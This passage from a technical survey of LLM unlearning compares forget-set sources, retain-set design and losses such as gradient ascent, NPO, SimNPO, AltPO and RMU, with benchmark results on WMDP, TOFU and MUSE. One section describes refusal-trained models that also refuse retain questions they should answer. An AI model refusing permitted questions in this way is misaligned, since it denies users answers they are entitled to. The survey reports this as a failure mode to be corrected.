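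| Forget set | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | Harry Potter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert selection or novel excerpts | 22.4 | 15.0 | 15.9 |
| Generated textbook | 17.8 | 17.3 | 28.1 |
| Filtered web text | 14.5 | 7.4 | – |
| Generated keyword facts | 8.7 | 14.1 | – |

The textbook was the best of the inexpensive options, but in biosecurity the expert set beat it in five of the six combinations. The textbook's higher average in cybersecurity is due mainly to one combination in which the expert set ruined Mistral's arithmetic. The Harry Potter figures may contain an error, because one run with the novels lists a 38% loss of general ability although none of its three general test scores fell by more than 5%. Correcting that entry would raise the novels' average to about 18.7, still well below the textbook's.

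A textbook about Harry Potter works better than the novels themselves, probably because the test consists of multiple-choice questions about the books, and a textbook states the relevant facts more directly than narrative prose does. The novels could work better on a test of verbatim recitation.

The results also depend heavily on the combination of data, model and method, which the averages don't show. With RMU, the textbook lowered Mistral's biosecurity accuracy to 30.9%, the same as the expert set did. On Llama3, RMU left accuracy at 49.2% with the textbook and 27.8% with the expert set, while the keyword facts had no effect. Diversity within the textbook had similarly mixed effects. Generating chapters directly, without subfields, audiences or bullet points, made the text more repetitive and lowered the score for biosecurity and Harry Potter, but hardly changed it for cybersecurity.

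Writing the textbook does not require a strong model. In a smaller test with one method, Mistral's own textbooks worked at least as well as GPT-4o-mini's, but Llama3 did worse with its own biosecurity text. Having a model write its own forget set is also a simple case of extracting forget data from the target model.

However, the procedure is not fully automatic. For every forget set, Zhu and colleagues tried many settings and selected the best three, partly by accuracy on the benchmark's own questions about the target. Someone who wants to unlearn a new topic from its name alone would have to write such questions or guess the settings.

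### Why a small subset can suffice

In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much forget data a method needs. They unlearned with random subsets of the WMDP and MUSE forget sets, compared the results with unlearning on the full sets, and found that even 5% of the data was enough. On WMDP's biosecurity questions, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy from 64.7% to 30.5% with the full set, and to 28.0% on average over five random 5% subsets. MMLU accuracy was 57.5% with the full set and 56.7% with the subsets. Results with NPO were similar, and more sophisticated ways of choosing the subset did little or no better than random selection.

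The small subsets required longer training. RMU normally goes through the full forget set once, but it needed more than 70 passes over a 1% subset to achieve comparable forgetting. Seventy passes over 1% of the documents process about 70% as much text as one pass over all of them, so the operator has less data to collect but saves little computation.

One explanation is that the methods are robust and generalise from a few examples of a topic to the rest, as a safety team would hope. Another is that the benchmarks are easy because the documents in their forget sets are so correlated that whatever disrupts the model on a few of them disrupts it on all. Pal and colleagues favour the second explanation and suspect that the effect might shrink considerably with independent examples.

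Two of their own results support this view. They had OpenAI's o1 model pick out the words in a subset that were most relevant to biosecurity, and unlearning with those words alone achieved most of the effect. A string of disconnected terms states no facts, so it is very unlikely that the method was removing facts one by one. The model more likely learned to malfunction whenever biosecurity vocabulary appears.

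The results on MUSE are even harder to reconcile with deleting only particular records. A model retrained without 5% of the Harry Potter passages would still be able to recite many of the others. But RMU and NPO, trained on a small part of the forget set, largely stopped the model from reciting the rest as well. This is useful to a publisher who wants the whole series suppressed, but it suggests that the methods respond to broad features of the text, such as names or style, rather than to the influence of particular records.

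When the items in a target are independent of each other, a small subset should not be enough, because an author's birthplace does not reveal her father's occupation. Consistent with this, *From Anchors to Supervision* finds that lower coverage weakens the forgetting of an entity. The present evidence therefore suggests that the 5% result reflects the nature of WMDP and MUSE more than the strength of the methods. A more demanding test would leave an entire part of the target out of the forget set, such as all documents on one family of viruses, and then question the model about that part.

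Models with equal scores can also differ in how easily they regain the unlearned knowledge. Adversarial prompts recovered about as much biosecurity knowledge from models unlearned with 5% of the data as from models unlearned with all of it. But when Pal and colleagues fine-tuned the models on unrelated arithmetic problems, the models unlearned with less data in some cases regained more of that knowledge, and faster.

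### How the retain set draws the boundary

The forget set contains examples of what an unlearning method should change, but only the retain set indicates how far that change should extend. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses two questions from TOFU as examples. One asks for the full name of the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date in 1956 (Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti), and the other asks for that of the author born in Taipei on a date in 1991 (Hsiao Yun-Hwa). Suppose, for example, that the model has to forget the first author and remember the second.

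Gradient ascent may suppress the first answer most easily by weakening whatever makes the model reply to this form of question with a name, which would also damage the answer about Hsiao. If the second question is in the retain set, such an update increases the retain loss, so the procedure has to find a change that depends on the place and date of birth. A retain set of general Wikipedia text doesn't penalise the update in this way, because a model can still predict encyclopaedic prose while failing every question of this form.

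Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, tested how much the form of a question matters. To find questions of similar form, they first replaced names and dates with placeholders and then computed

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)}$$

Here $d$ is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other, and $|s|$ is the length of string $s$. "Born in Rome" and "Born in Riga" are each 12 characters long and differ by three substitutions, so their similarity is 1 − 3/12 = 0.75. Replacing both cities with the same placeholder raises the similarity to 1.

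One study compared how much unlearning damages different neighbours of the target. Models had to forget ten well-known people and, in a separate experiment, some of the fictitious authors in TOFU. If the target is J. K. Rowling, one kind of neighbour is another writer, such as Mark Twain, and a second is someone connected with her work, such as Emma Watson. The third is a question of the same form about an unrelated person, such as when Nelson Mandela was born. Earlier work had concentrated on profession and personal connections, but performance fell most on the same-form questions. It fell further when a question shared both its form and its subject area with the forget set.

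Same-form questions also made the best retain set overall. They protected other questions of that form and did at least as well as the alternatives on the remaining neighbours. This may not hold for all forget data, since Chang and Lee used question-answer pairs with recurring templates. Biosecurity research papers have no comparable template, so subject matter and vocabulary may matter more there.

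An operator can also vary the wording of the forget set. Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the forget questions into varied structures before unlearning, so that the target was no longer tied to one template. Forgetting was then faster and conflicted less with general performance.

Peleg and colleagues examined the boundary in more detail. For the Challenger disaster, their benchmark SUITE includes questions about the shuttle itself (such as the year of its first flight), questions with the same template about unrelated subjects (such as Usain Bolt's 100-metre time), and questions that share a word with the target (such as the depth of the Challenger Deep). They first trained with a simpler dataset. Its forget set had direct questions about the disaster, and its retain set had questions on related topics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after unlearning. GradDiff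 combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

| Llama-3.2-3B | General knowledge | Same template | Shared word | Same shuttle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 86 | 36 | 70 | 44 |
| GradDiff | 64 | 6 | 42 | 0 |
| NPO | 85 | 26 | 58 | 16 |
| RMU | 84 | 34 | 56 | 0 |

NPO and RMU removed most or all of the model's knowledge about the shuttle that was unrelated to the disaster, but an evaluator who asked only general questions would have found almost no damage. RMU also followed an accidental feature of its data, disrupting answers wherever "Challenger" was capitalized but not where it was in lower case.

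The researchers then trained on SUITE's data, whose retain set contains separate examples of all these neighbours. The share of correct answers over all retain questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2% for GradDiff, close to the original model's 51.1%. For NPO it barely changed, but the model output far fewer of the facts it was meant to forget. RMU preserved slightly more but still failed to forget, since each of the 25 facts could be elicited by at least one question. SUITE also adds more varied questions to the forget set, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the retain set. It does show that a method's apparent weakness can come partly from its data, and that better data do not help every method.

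*Opt-Out* (2024) argues that general text may not separate an entity from related knowledge, so it selects ten people whose Wikipedia pages link to and from the target's page. But neighbours do not always make a large difference. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, using constructed neighbours instead of Wikipedia text as the retain set raises the score on neighbouring knowledge by only one to two points on a 100-point scale.

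The disadvantage of close neighbours is that they can contain part of the target. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) measured word overlap between samples of 1,000 documents from WMDP's forget and retain sets. In biology, the overlap was 20.8% for single words and 5.5% for pairs of adjacent words. The single-word overlap was higher in cybersecurity. Much of this is presumably ordinary scientific vocabulary. But if a forget document and a retain document both explain the same technique, the two parts of the objective push the model in opposite directions. Someone has to decide whether the model should know the technique before any choice of data can resolve this conflict.

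### Spillover onto related knowledge

Unlearning also damages knowledge near the target in the hazardous-knowledge experiments. Zhu and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set. With the expert biosecurity data, RMU lowered Mistral's overall MMLU accuracy only from 59.6% to 56.9%, but accuracy on MMLU's college medicine questions fell from 57.8% to 44.3%.

An unlearned model can also fail on harmless questions because of the text around them. *RA²* (Ling, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) placed a WMDP question before an ordinary MMLU question and scored only the MMLU answer. A model unlearned with RMU scored 56.4% on MMLU alone and 29.4% with the added question, not far above chance. A model unlearned with the paper's own method, which moves activations on forget text towards those typical of retain text, scored 56.6% and 43.0%. Much of RMU's loss was therefore avoidable, though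 some may come from the distraction of the added question. In another example, the RMU model correctly named chlorophyll as the pigment that makes plants green, but produced a meaningless string of letters when the question followed a preface about biosecurity review.

TOFU models are similarly vulnerable. *BLUR* (2025) combines questions about forgotten and retained authors in one prompt. For a variant of gradient ascent, this reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones for the retained authors from 0.59 to 0.38. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, suggests why testing the two kinds of question separately misses this problem. A method can pass separate tests by acting as a classifier that recognises forget questions and disrupts the answers, but it then has no good response to a prompt that contains both kinds. This would also explain why a few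 keywords were enough in Pal and colleagues' experiment.

*Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu et al., 2026) reports that removing one entity can weaken a model's knowledge of others that share its internal representations, including some with no obvious connection to it. A retain set chosen by topic or wording would probably omit those, so operators would have to look for shared representations inside the model before unlearning anything.

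## How the training objective shapes what is forgotten

Even with well-chosen forget and retain sets, the kind of forgetting depends on the loss. The correct answer to the TOFU question about the author born in Kuwait City is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. In an example from *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), a model unlearned with NPO instead gives the made-up name Fatima Al-Sabah. A model trained on refusals would say that it does not know, and one damaged by gradient ascent might repeat a single word. A test that only searches for the correct name would score all three replies equally, because none of them contains it.

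### Gradient ascent

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. It minimises

$$\ell_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to the original answer $y$. The method needs only the tokens to be forgotten. It works on a news article as readily as on a question with an answer, and does not require a second model or a replacement text. Operators usually add a retain loss, which turns it into the GradDiff method of the previous section.

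The gradient ascent loss has no minimum. Lowering an answer's probability from 1 to 0.001 reduces the loss by 6.9, and lowering it again to 0.000001 reduces it by another 6.9, although the model had practically stopped giving the answer after the first step. In ordinary training, the gradient on the correct token's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's current probability, so training slows down as $p$ approaches 1. Gradient ascent reverses the gradient's direction but keeps its size, which is 0.01 when $p$ is 0.99 and 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01. TheGradient is therefore largest for tokens that the model has already stopped predicting, and the resulting updates change weights that the model also uses for other text.

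*Negative Preference Optimization* reports that on TOFU's 1% split, Forget Quality peaked at the sixth update and then fell drastically, along with the model's general performance. The paper calls this catastrophic collapse. An operator could stop early, but the right time to stop varied from case to case without a clear pattern.

A loss that lowers the probability of the target text does not determine where that probability goes. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) points out that suppressing one token need not make the model uncertain, since the model can predict another with equal confidence. According to *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025), NPO and similar methods move probability to related wordings. A model can then paraphrase the sensitive answer while scores based on the original wording fall almost to zero. Such losses therefore seem better suited to passages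 that a model should not recite than to facts that can be phrased in many ways.

### Replacement answers and refusals

The operator can instead specify what the model should say, with the loss $-\log \pi_\theta(y_f\mid x)$, as in the common objective. Maini and colleagues paired forget questions with replies such as "I don't know", drawn from a list of 100. This loss has a minimum, unlike the loss of gradient ascent. The method needs prompts where a reply makes sense, so it suits questions about a person much better than pages of a novel. Eldan and Russinovich avoided this limit by computing a substitute for each token of the running text.

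Learning a new reply does not necessarily weaken the old one. Yuan and colleagues found that training on refusals hardly changed the probability of the original answers. One explanation is that only the beginning of the reply has to change. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, and training lowers the first to 0.1. The model will now probably start with a refusal, but the average token probability of the original answer is still about 0.95. Anyone who supplies the first word of that answer may get the rest. This would also fit the result of Krishnan and colleagues, whose models refused questions about a person's employer but could still complete a sentence naming it.

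Plausible false answers have the same weakness. *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) trained a model only on such answers for TOFU's 10% split. Forget Quality rose from about 2 × 10⁻²⁰ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁵, still far below the usual threshold of 0.05.

In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that training on replacement answers can strengthen the knowledge it is meant to remove. Their score for how strongly the weights encode an answer should be near zero after unlearning, but it rose for the forget set with both models and on all three TOFU splits, for example from 0.56 to 0.80 for the small model Phi-1.5 on the 5% split. Their analysis suggests that the method removes knowledge only early in training and may later help the model relearn it.

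### Negative preference optimization

NPO keeps the direction of gradient ascent but adds a brake. It derives from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training models on pairs of responses of which people preferred one. DPO makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, measuring both changes against a frozen copy of the starting model. NPO treats the answer in the forget set as the rejected response and leaves out the preferred one. Its loss is

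$$\ell_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{b}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\big[\log(1+r^{b})\big], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen model from before unlearning, and $b$ is a positive number that the operator sets (the papers call it $\beta$). The ratio $r$ is 1 at the start and 0.1 when the answer has become ten times less likely. The gradient of this loss is the gradient of ascent multiplied by

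$$w = \frac{2r^{b}}{1+r^{b}}$$

With $b = 1$, the weight at the start is 2/(1 + 1) = 1, so the first update is the same as in gradient ascent. At $r = 0.1$ the weight is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18, and at $r = 0.01$ it is about 0.02. An answer loses its influence on training as the model forgets it. AdamW, the optimiser in these experiments, rescales updates, so this weight matters mainly relative to the other forget examples and to the retain loss.

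NPO limits the damage because its loss has little left to fall once $r$ is small. With $b = 1$, the loss falls from 1.39 at the start to 0.19 at $r = 0.1$, and can then fall by at most another 0.19. Under gradient ascent, pushing $r$ from 0.1 to 0.001 would lower the loss by 4.6. If the forget and retain losses have equal weight, that push lowers the total loss under gradient ascent even when it raises the retain loss by 4, whereas under NPO it raises the total if the retain loss rises by more than 0.19.

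NPO slows the model's drift without stopping it, because the weight it gives each forget example never reaches zero. *Negative Preference Optimization* proves this for a simple logistic classifier whose forget examples are nearly unrelated to each other. The distance from the starting parameters grows in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO.

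Operators often choose a smaller $b$. Wang and colleagues used 0.5 for NPO on all three TOFU splits, and 0.1 is a common choice for DPO. The table gives the weight for each value.

| Ratio $r$ | $b = 1$ | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.77 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.002 | 0.40 |

The last row is less extreme than it looks, because $r$ is a product over all tokens of the answer. If each of 20 tokens becomes only half as likely, $r$ is already about 0.000001, and with $b = 1$ the answer would have almost no further effect on NPO training. A smaller $b$ lets forgetting continue for longer but weakens the protection, and as $b$ approaches zero, NPO turns into gradient ascent. For a passage of several hundred tokens, even a small drop in each token's probability makes $r$ tiny. This may be why *Per-parameter Task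 Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the loss as suitable for question-answer pairs, although researchers also use it on longer texts.

On TOFU's 10% split, NPO with a retain loss was the only method in the original experiments that achieved meaningful forgetting while largely preserving general performance. Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 also improved Forget Quality. *Negative Preference Optimization* conjectures that the retain loss preserves the form of the answers while the NPO term removes the facts. The method could also handle forget sets with 50% and 90% of the authors, but only with the retain weight raised to 5 and 12, respectively. NPO is therefore general across forget set sizes only in the weaker sense, because these larger sets need new settings.

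The frozen reference model becomes a problem if deletion requests arrive one after another. When Yuan and colleagues used NPO to remove 1% of TOFU ten times in a row, general performance fell to almost zero within a few requests, although it had remained acceptable when they removed 5% or 10% at once. They attribute the collapse to using the model produced by each request as the reference for the next. This resets the ratio $r$ to 1 each time, so the updates return to full strength. Using the original model as the reference throughout prevented the collapse, but it requires the operator to store a copy that still contains the data people asked to delete.

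### SimNPO and AltPO

SimNPO removes the reference model. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, argue that NPO's brake depends on how far an answer has moved from its starting probability, when it should depend on how likely the answer still is. The gradient weight in SimNPO is

$$w' = \frac{1}{|y|}\cdot\frac{2q^{b}}{1+q^{b}}, \qquad q = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $q$ is their average probability (a geometric mean). Consider an answer that the original model hardly knew, with $q = 0.1$. NPO starts with a weight of 1, as for every other answer. With $b = 1$, SimNPO starts with 0.18 before the division by length, so more of the training goes to answers that the model knows well. Dividing by length keeps long answers, whose gradients add up over many tokens, from dominating the early updates.

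Results on TOFU support this diagnosis. On the 5% split, NPO had a Forget Quality of 0.58 for the shorter half of the answers and 0.81 for the longer half. For the whole set, Fan and colleagues report 0.99 for SimNPO and 0.79 for NPO, with almost the same Model Utility. On the books part of MUSE, the model scored 67.0 on questions about retained material before unlearning, 48.3 after SimNPO and 23.7 after NPO. Neither method did well on news. On questions about the forgotten articles, the model scored 44.8 after SimNPO and 56.9 after NPO, compared with 33.3 for a retrained model.

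SimNPO's design suits forget sets whose answers vary in length and familiarity, and operators who cannot keep the original model. But its lack of a reference model may also be a weakness. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) notes that nothing in the forget loss keeps the model near its starting point, and finds that general performance drops sharply even with a retain loss. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), which compares methods in a common framework, ranks SimNPO among the strong performers but warns that the rankings are sensitive.

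AltPO (alternate preference optimization) restores the half of DPO that NPO omits. Mekala and colleagues had the model itself write five plausible but different answers to each forget question. They used these as preferred responses and the original answer as the rejected one:

$$\ell_{\text{AltPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{b}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1+(r/r_a)^{b}\big)\big]$$

The ratio $r_a$ is $r$ computed for the alternative answer. Training can therefore lower this loss by making the alternative more likely, the original less likely, or both. If the alternative becomes ten times more likely and the original ten times less likely, $r/r_a$ is 0.01, which NPO could reach only by making the original a hundred times less likely.

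AltPO's main benefit is that the model keeps giving sensible replies. On TOFU's 10% split, AltPO and NPO had similar Forget Quality (0.74 and 0.68), but a language model judge rated 86% of AltPO's replies to the forget questions as sensible and consistent with the question. For NPO, the figure was 20% in the main comparison and 52% in a separate set of runs. Both halves of the loss are necessary, since Forget Quality fell to about 3 × 10⁻¹² when Mekala and colleagues removed the term that pushes the model away from the original answer.

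AltPO needs questions with factual answers, a reference model and a source of credible alternative answers, so it fits a person's biography better than a novel or a field of science. It also trains the model to give false answers. With one alternative per question, the model's replies had an average probability of 0.87. With ten, the average fell to 0.65, but Forget Quality was also lower than with five. Mekala and colleagues suggest filtering out uncertain replies when the model is in use.

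### Representation misdirection

The losses so far depend on the probabilities of particular tokens. RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), the method of Li and colleagues, instead acts inside the model. As a text passes through the layers, each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. The operator chooses one layer and draws a random direction $u$, which stays fixed. Training then minimises

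$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big\|h_\theta(x)-c\,u\big\|^2 \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big\|h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\|^2$$

where $h_\theta(x)$ is the activation at the chosen layer, $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the same activation in the frozen original model, and $c$ sets the size of the target. In a toy model with two numbers per activation, a token from a virology paper might have the activation (3, −1). With $u$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $c$ = 2, the target is (1.2, 1.6), and the squared distance is 1.8² + 2.6² = 10. Training changes the weights until forget text produces activations near the target, and the later layers then receive a signal that has little to do with the text. For retain text, the second term keeps the activations close to their original values.

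RMU needs no questions or answers, so it suits topics that the operator can represent only by documents, such as biosecurity. Its forget loss also has a minimum, at the target. But the loss treats every token of a forget document as equally undesirable, whether it is part of a dangerous detail or an ordinary sentence. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises RMU for this and argues for changing only selected features. RMU is therefore poorly suited to forgetting a single fact in an otherwise harmless text, as the spillover in the Challenger experiments also suggests.

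The method is also sensitive to its settings. Wang and colleagues tried layers 11, 22 and 33 of Llama-2-7B on TOFU and found that layer 22 worked best. A badly chosen $c$ could have the opposite of the intended effect. The Adaptive RMU variant reduces this problem. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it as making the size of the target proportional to that of the original activation, so one setting can serve layers whose activations differ in scale.

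*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) replaced the random target direction with one that represents truthfulness in the model. The unlearned models then scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions. The choice of direction can therefore give the model new behaviour unrelated to the knowledge being removed, and an evaluator who tests only for hazardous knowledge and general ability could miss it.

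### Targeted and untargeted forgetting

Yuan and colleagues call an unlearning method targeted if the operator specifies the new response, as in refusal training, and untargeted otherwise. Gradient ascent and NPO are untargeted because they only discourage the old answer. RMU is also untargeted in this sense.

Untargeted forgetting risks hallucination, in which the model generates a plausible but made-up answer. Imitating the retrained reference model does not avoid this, because the reference hallucinates too. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the replies of TOFU's reference model to the forget questions, and it classified 74% as hallucinations. One reply described Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father as a renowned makeup artist and her mother as a research scientist, but in her fictional TOFU biography her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed. Yuan and colleagues worry that real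 people might have to disclose the truth to correct such statements, and recommend that models show ignorance or avoid the subject.

Mekala and colleagues take almost the opposite view. They want an unlearned model to answer fluently and plausibly, even if it hallucinates, because a model that was never trained on data about the person would do the same. Strange replies could also reveal that someone had asked for a deletion. The disagreement comes from the two tests of success, so better experiments alone would not resolve it. Some hallucination is correct if the model should match the retrained reference, but a refusal is usually better for protecting a person from a model's output about her.

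Targeted forgetting can cause excessive ignorance, where the model also refuses questions it should answer. Forget and retain questions resemble each other, so training the model to refuse forget questions also makes it likely to refuse retain questions. The usual retain loss rewards the correct answer but does not directly penalise refusals. Yuan and colleagues therefore add a term, answer preservation, that compares the probabilities of the correct answer and a refusal for each retain question. The term has little influence while the answer is much more likely than the refusal, and its influence grows as that gap narrows.

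One proposed method for untargeted forgetting trains the model towards maximum entropy, where every token in the vocabulary is equally likely to come next. Unlike gradient ascent, this has a definite end point. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* refines the method by equalising the probabilities of only the most likely tokens, because the thousands of improbable ones take up most of the computation and hardly affect the output.

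Yuan and colleagues tested these losses on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 20 real people as the target. Higher is better in every column of the table. The first column combines several measures on questions about other people, the second measures forgetting, and the third is accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. All methods except answer preservation used the ordinary retain loss.

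| Method | Other people | Forgetting | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.49 |
| Refusals | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Refusals with answer preservation | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.34 |

The first column is a harmonic mean, so the 0.00 for refusals does not mean that the model had lost everything. Still, both new losses clearly reduced the collateral damage. Maximum entropy did best overall, but it moves the model away from the retrained reference, which would not assign equal probability to every next token. It is therefore better suited to making knowledge unavailable than to imitating deletion.

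### What the gradients reveal

To study when and where in the model the damage arises, which final scores do not show, Wang and colleagues use a quantity they call the G-effect. At each update, they take the dot product of the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the model's ordinary prediction loss on some data. To a first approximation, a negative value means the update makes the model worse on those data. With a step size of 0.01, for example, a G-effect of −50 would raise the prediction loss by about 0.5. An ideal method would have strongly negative values on the forget set and zero or positive values on everything else.

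None of the losses Wang and colleagues examined met this standard on TOFU's 5% split with Llama-2-7B. Under gradient ascent, the values for the forget set started near zero and fell to about −350,000, and those for the other data followed closely. The effects were largest in the early layers, which they associate with general knowledge. NPO had much smaller effects that levelled off sooner, and it damaged other data less than it affected the target. Besides stopping training early, its weights tended to favour examples whose removal did little harm elsewhere. RMU, much like gradient ascent, damaged other data about as much as it affected the target.

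Wang and colleagues used these findings to design new losses. One, weighted gradient ascent, multiplies each token's term by $p^{\alpha}$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. With $\alpha = 7$, which they used for the 10% split, the weight is 0.48 at $p = 0.9$ but only 0.008 at $p = 0.5$. The loss therefore has little effect on a token whose probability has fallen below 0.5, which may no longer be the model's first choice. A second loss applies NPO's weight to each token separately rather than to the whole answer.

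The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B on the 10% split. The first two columns show their score for how strongly the weights encode the answers. This score should stay high for retained answers and fall for forgotten ones. All methods also penalised changes in the model's predictions on the retain set.

| Method | Retained answers | Forgotten answers | Model Utility | Forget Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
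| Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.62 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| NPO | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Token-wise NPO | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

Weighted gradient ascent has the best combination of the first two scores but a much lower Forget Quality than NPO. Wang and colleagues say that removing knowledge completely and matching the retrained reference are generally aligned aims, and they treat a similar conflict on the 5% split as an exception. Their results on the 10% split suggest that such conflicts are not so rare with this model.

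The Forget Quality for NPO is also very low. Mekala and colleagues obtained 0.68, five orders of magnitude higher, for the same method and split with the chat version of the same model. They trained for longer and chose their settings by the balance of Forget Quality and Model Utility, while Wang and colleagues tuned differently. Because results can differ this much, comparing two losses is informative only when the same researchers tuned both in the same way.

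### Families of methods on hazardous knowledge

*LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve methods from three families on WMDP's biosecurity questions, using Llama-3 8B Instruct. The first family drives the model's predictions away from those of the original model and includes GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO. The second consists of RMU and its relatives. The third trains the model to refuse and includes DPO with refusals as preferred responses, as well as the answer preservation method of Yuan and colleagues.

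Fan and colleagues asked the models the usual multiple-choice questions, but also had them answer in their own words and checked whether the correct answer followed from the reply. To measure what the models had kept, they used multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, as well as instruction following and arithmetic word problems, which both require the model to write out its answer.

The first family removed the most knowledge on both kinds of question, but it also damaged other abilities in ways that were largely invisible on multiple-choice tests. NPO and RMU preserved similar scores on these tests, but NPO did much worse than RMU on tasks that required writing. Refusal methods seemed weak on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, presumably because a model that has learned to refuse can still pick the right letter when forced to choose. Some of them withheld much more in free answers, and DPO kept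 instruction following and arithmetic close to their original levels.

Averaged over these measures, RMU and its relatives offered the best balance, followed by the refusal methods and then the first family. The average weights multiple-choice and written answers equally, and an operator who cares mainly about removal might rank the methods differently. WMDP may also favour RMU, since Li and colleagues developed the two together. Fan and colleagues found that answer preservation markedly damaged general performance, which they attribute to its strict training on refusals. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, however, the same method was among the best at preserving knowledge about other people, so the ranking of losses seems to depend on the target.

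Retraining on some of the forget data restored less knowledge in models from the first family, but unlearning in the second family often survived fine-tuning on unrelated tasks better. The first family also resisted adversarial prompts better, though Fan and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the models could no longer write coherent answers, which would keep them from revealing much about any subject.

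These families overlap more than their names suggest. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) shows mathematically that gradient ascent, NPO and RMU all work by changing the model's internal representations. Even when the loss is defined only on output probabilities, its gradient has to pass through the activations to reach the earlier weights.

### Losses for other kinds of target

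All these methods assume that the operator can collect examples of the target in advance. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) targets the names of non-existent software packages that models invent when they write code. No list made in advance can cover these names, so the method uses a program to label the tokens of newly generated code. It applies NPO to the tokens that the program rejects and ordinary training to those it confirms, and a third term keeps the model's predictions on the remaining tokens close to the original model's. This helps when a program can check the behaviour, but no comparable checker exists for private facts or dangerous biology.

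The target of unlearning can also be a concept, such as gender, which a model might rely on when it assigns people to professions. *MPSelectTune* (2026) combines three losses. The first makes the model's predictions of the concept random, the second preserves its performance on the main task, and the third preserves ordinary text prediction. The operator therefore needs labels for both the concept and the task, which a publisher's novel or a set of virology papers doesn't provide.

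*EvoMU* (2026) uses a language model to design the loss. The model is instructed to write short Python functions that compute a loss from the probabilities of forget and retain texts under the current and original models. Each function must also specify the number of passes over the data and contain at least one fixed number that sets the trade-off. Gradient ascent and NPO fit this format, but RMU does not, because it needs activations, which the functions don't receive. If such a search worked for many datasets, the search itself would be the general method, even if it produced a different loss for each one.

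## Whether forgetting holds for other wordings and other benchmarks

Reports of successful unlearning often rest on one set of questions from one benchmark. The model may still give the answer when the question is reworded, and the method may fail on another dataset. Wording matters to both problems because it affects how far researchers can trust the scores they use to compare methods.

### One fact in four forms

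*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (Ye, Zhang and Wu, 2025) tested how far forgetting depends on the form of a question. Its benchmark, ORT, covers 200 famous people whom the models had already learned about in ordinary training. Each person has simple questions ("When was Stephen King born?"), fill-in-the-blank sentences, multiple-choice questions, and spelling questions, which the model must answer one character at a time. The multiple-choice questions cover the same knowledge as the fill-in-the-blank sentences, and the spelling questions the same as the simple ones, so a difference within either pair comes from the form alone.

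Multiple-choice answers and spelled-out answers use tokens that unlearning did not affect. Training can make "1947" improbable near King's name without changing the probability of "A", the label of the option that contains 1947. Spelling out a word also uses different tokens from writing it normally.

Ye and colleagues applied refusal training and DPO to questions and answers about people, and gradient ascent and NPO to running text about the same people. The table shows the percentage by which each method lowered the probability of the correct answer in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. ROCR is their own method.

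| Method | Simple question | Blank | Multiple choice | Spelling |
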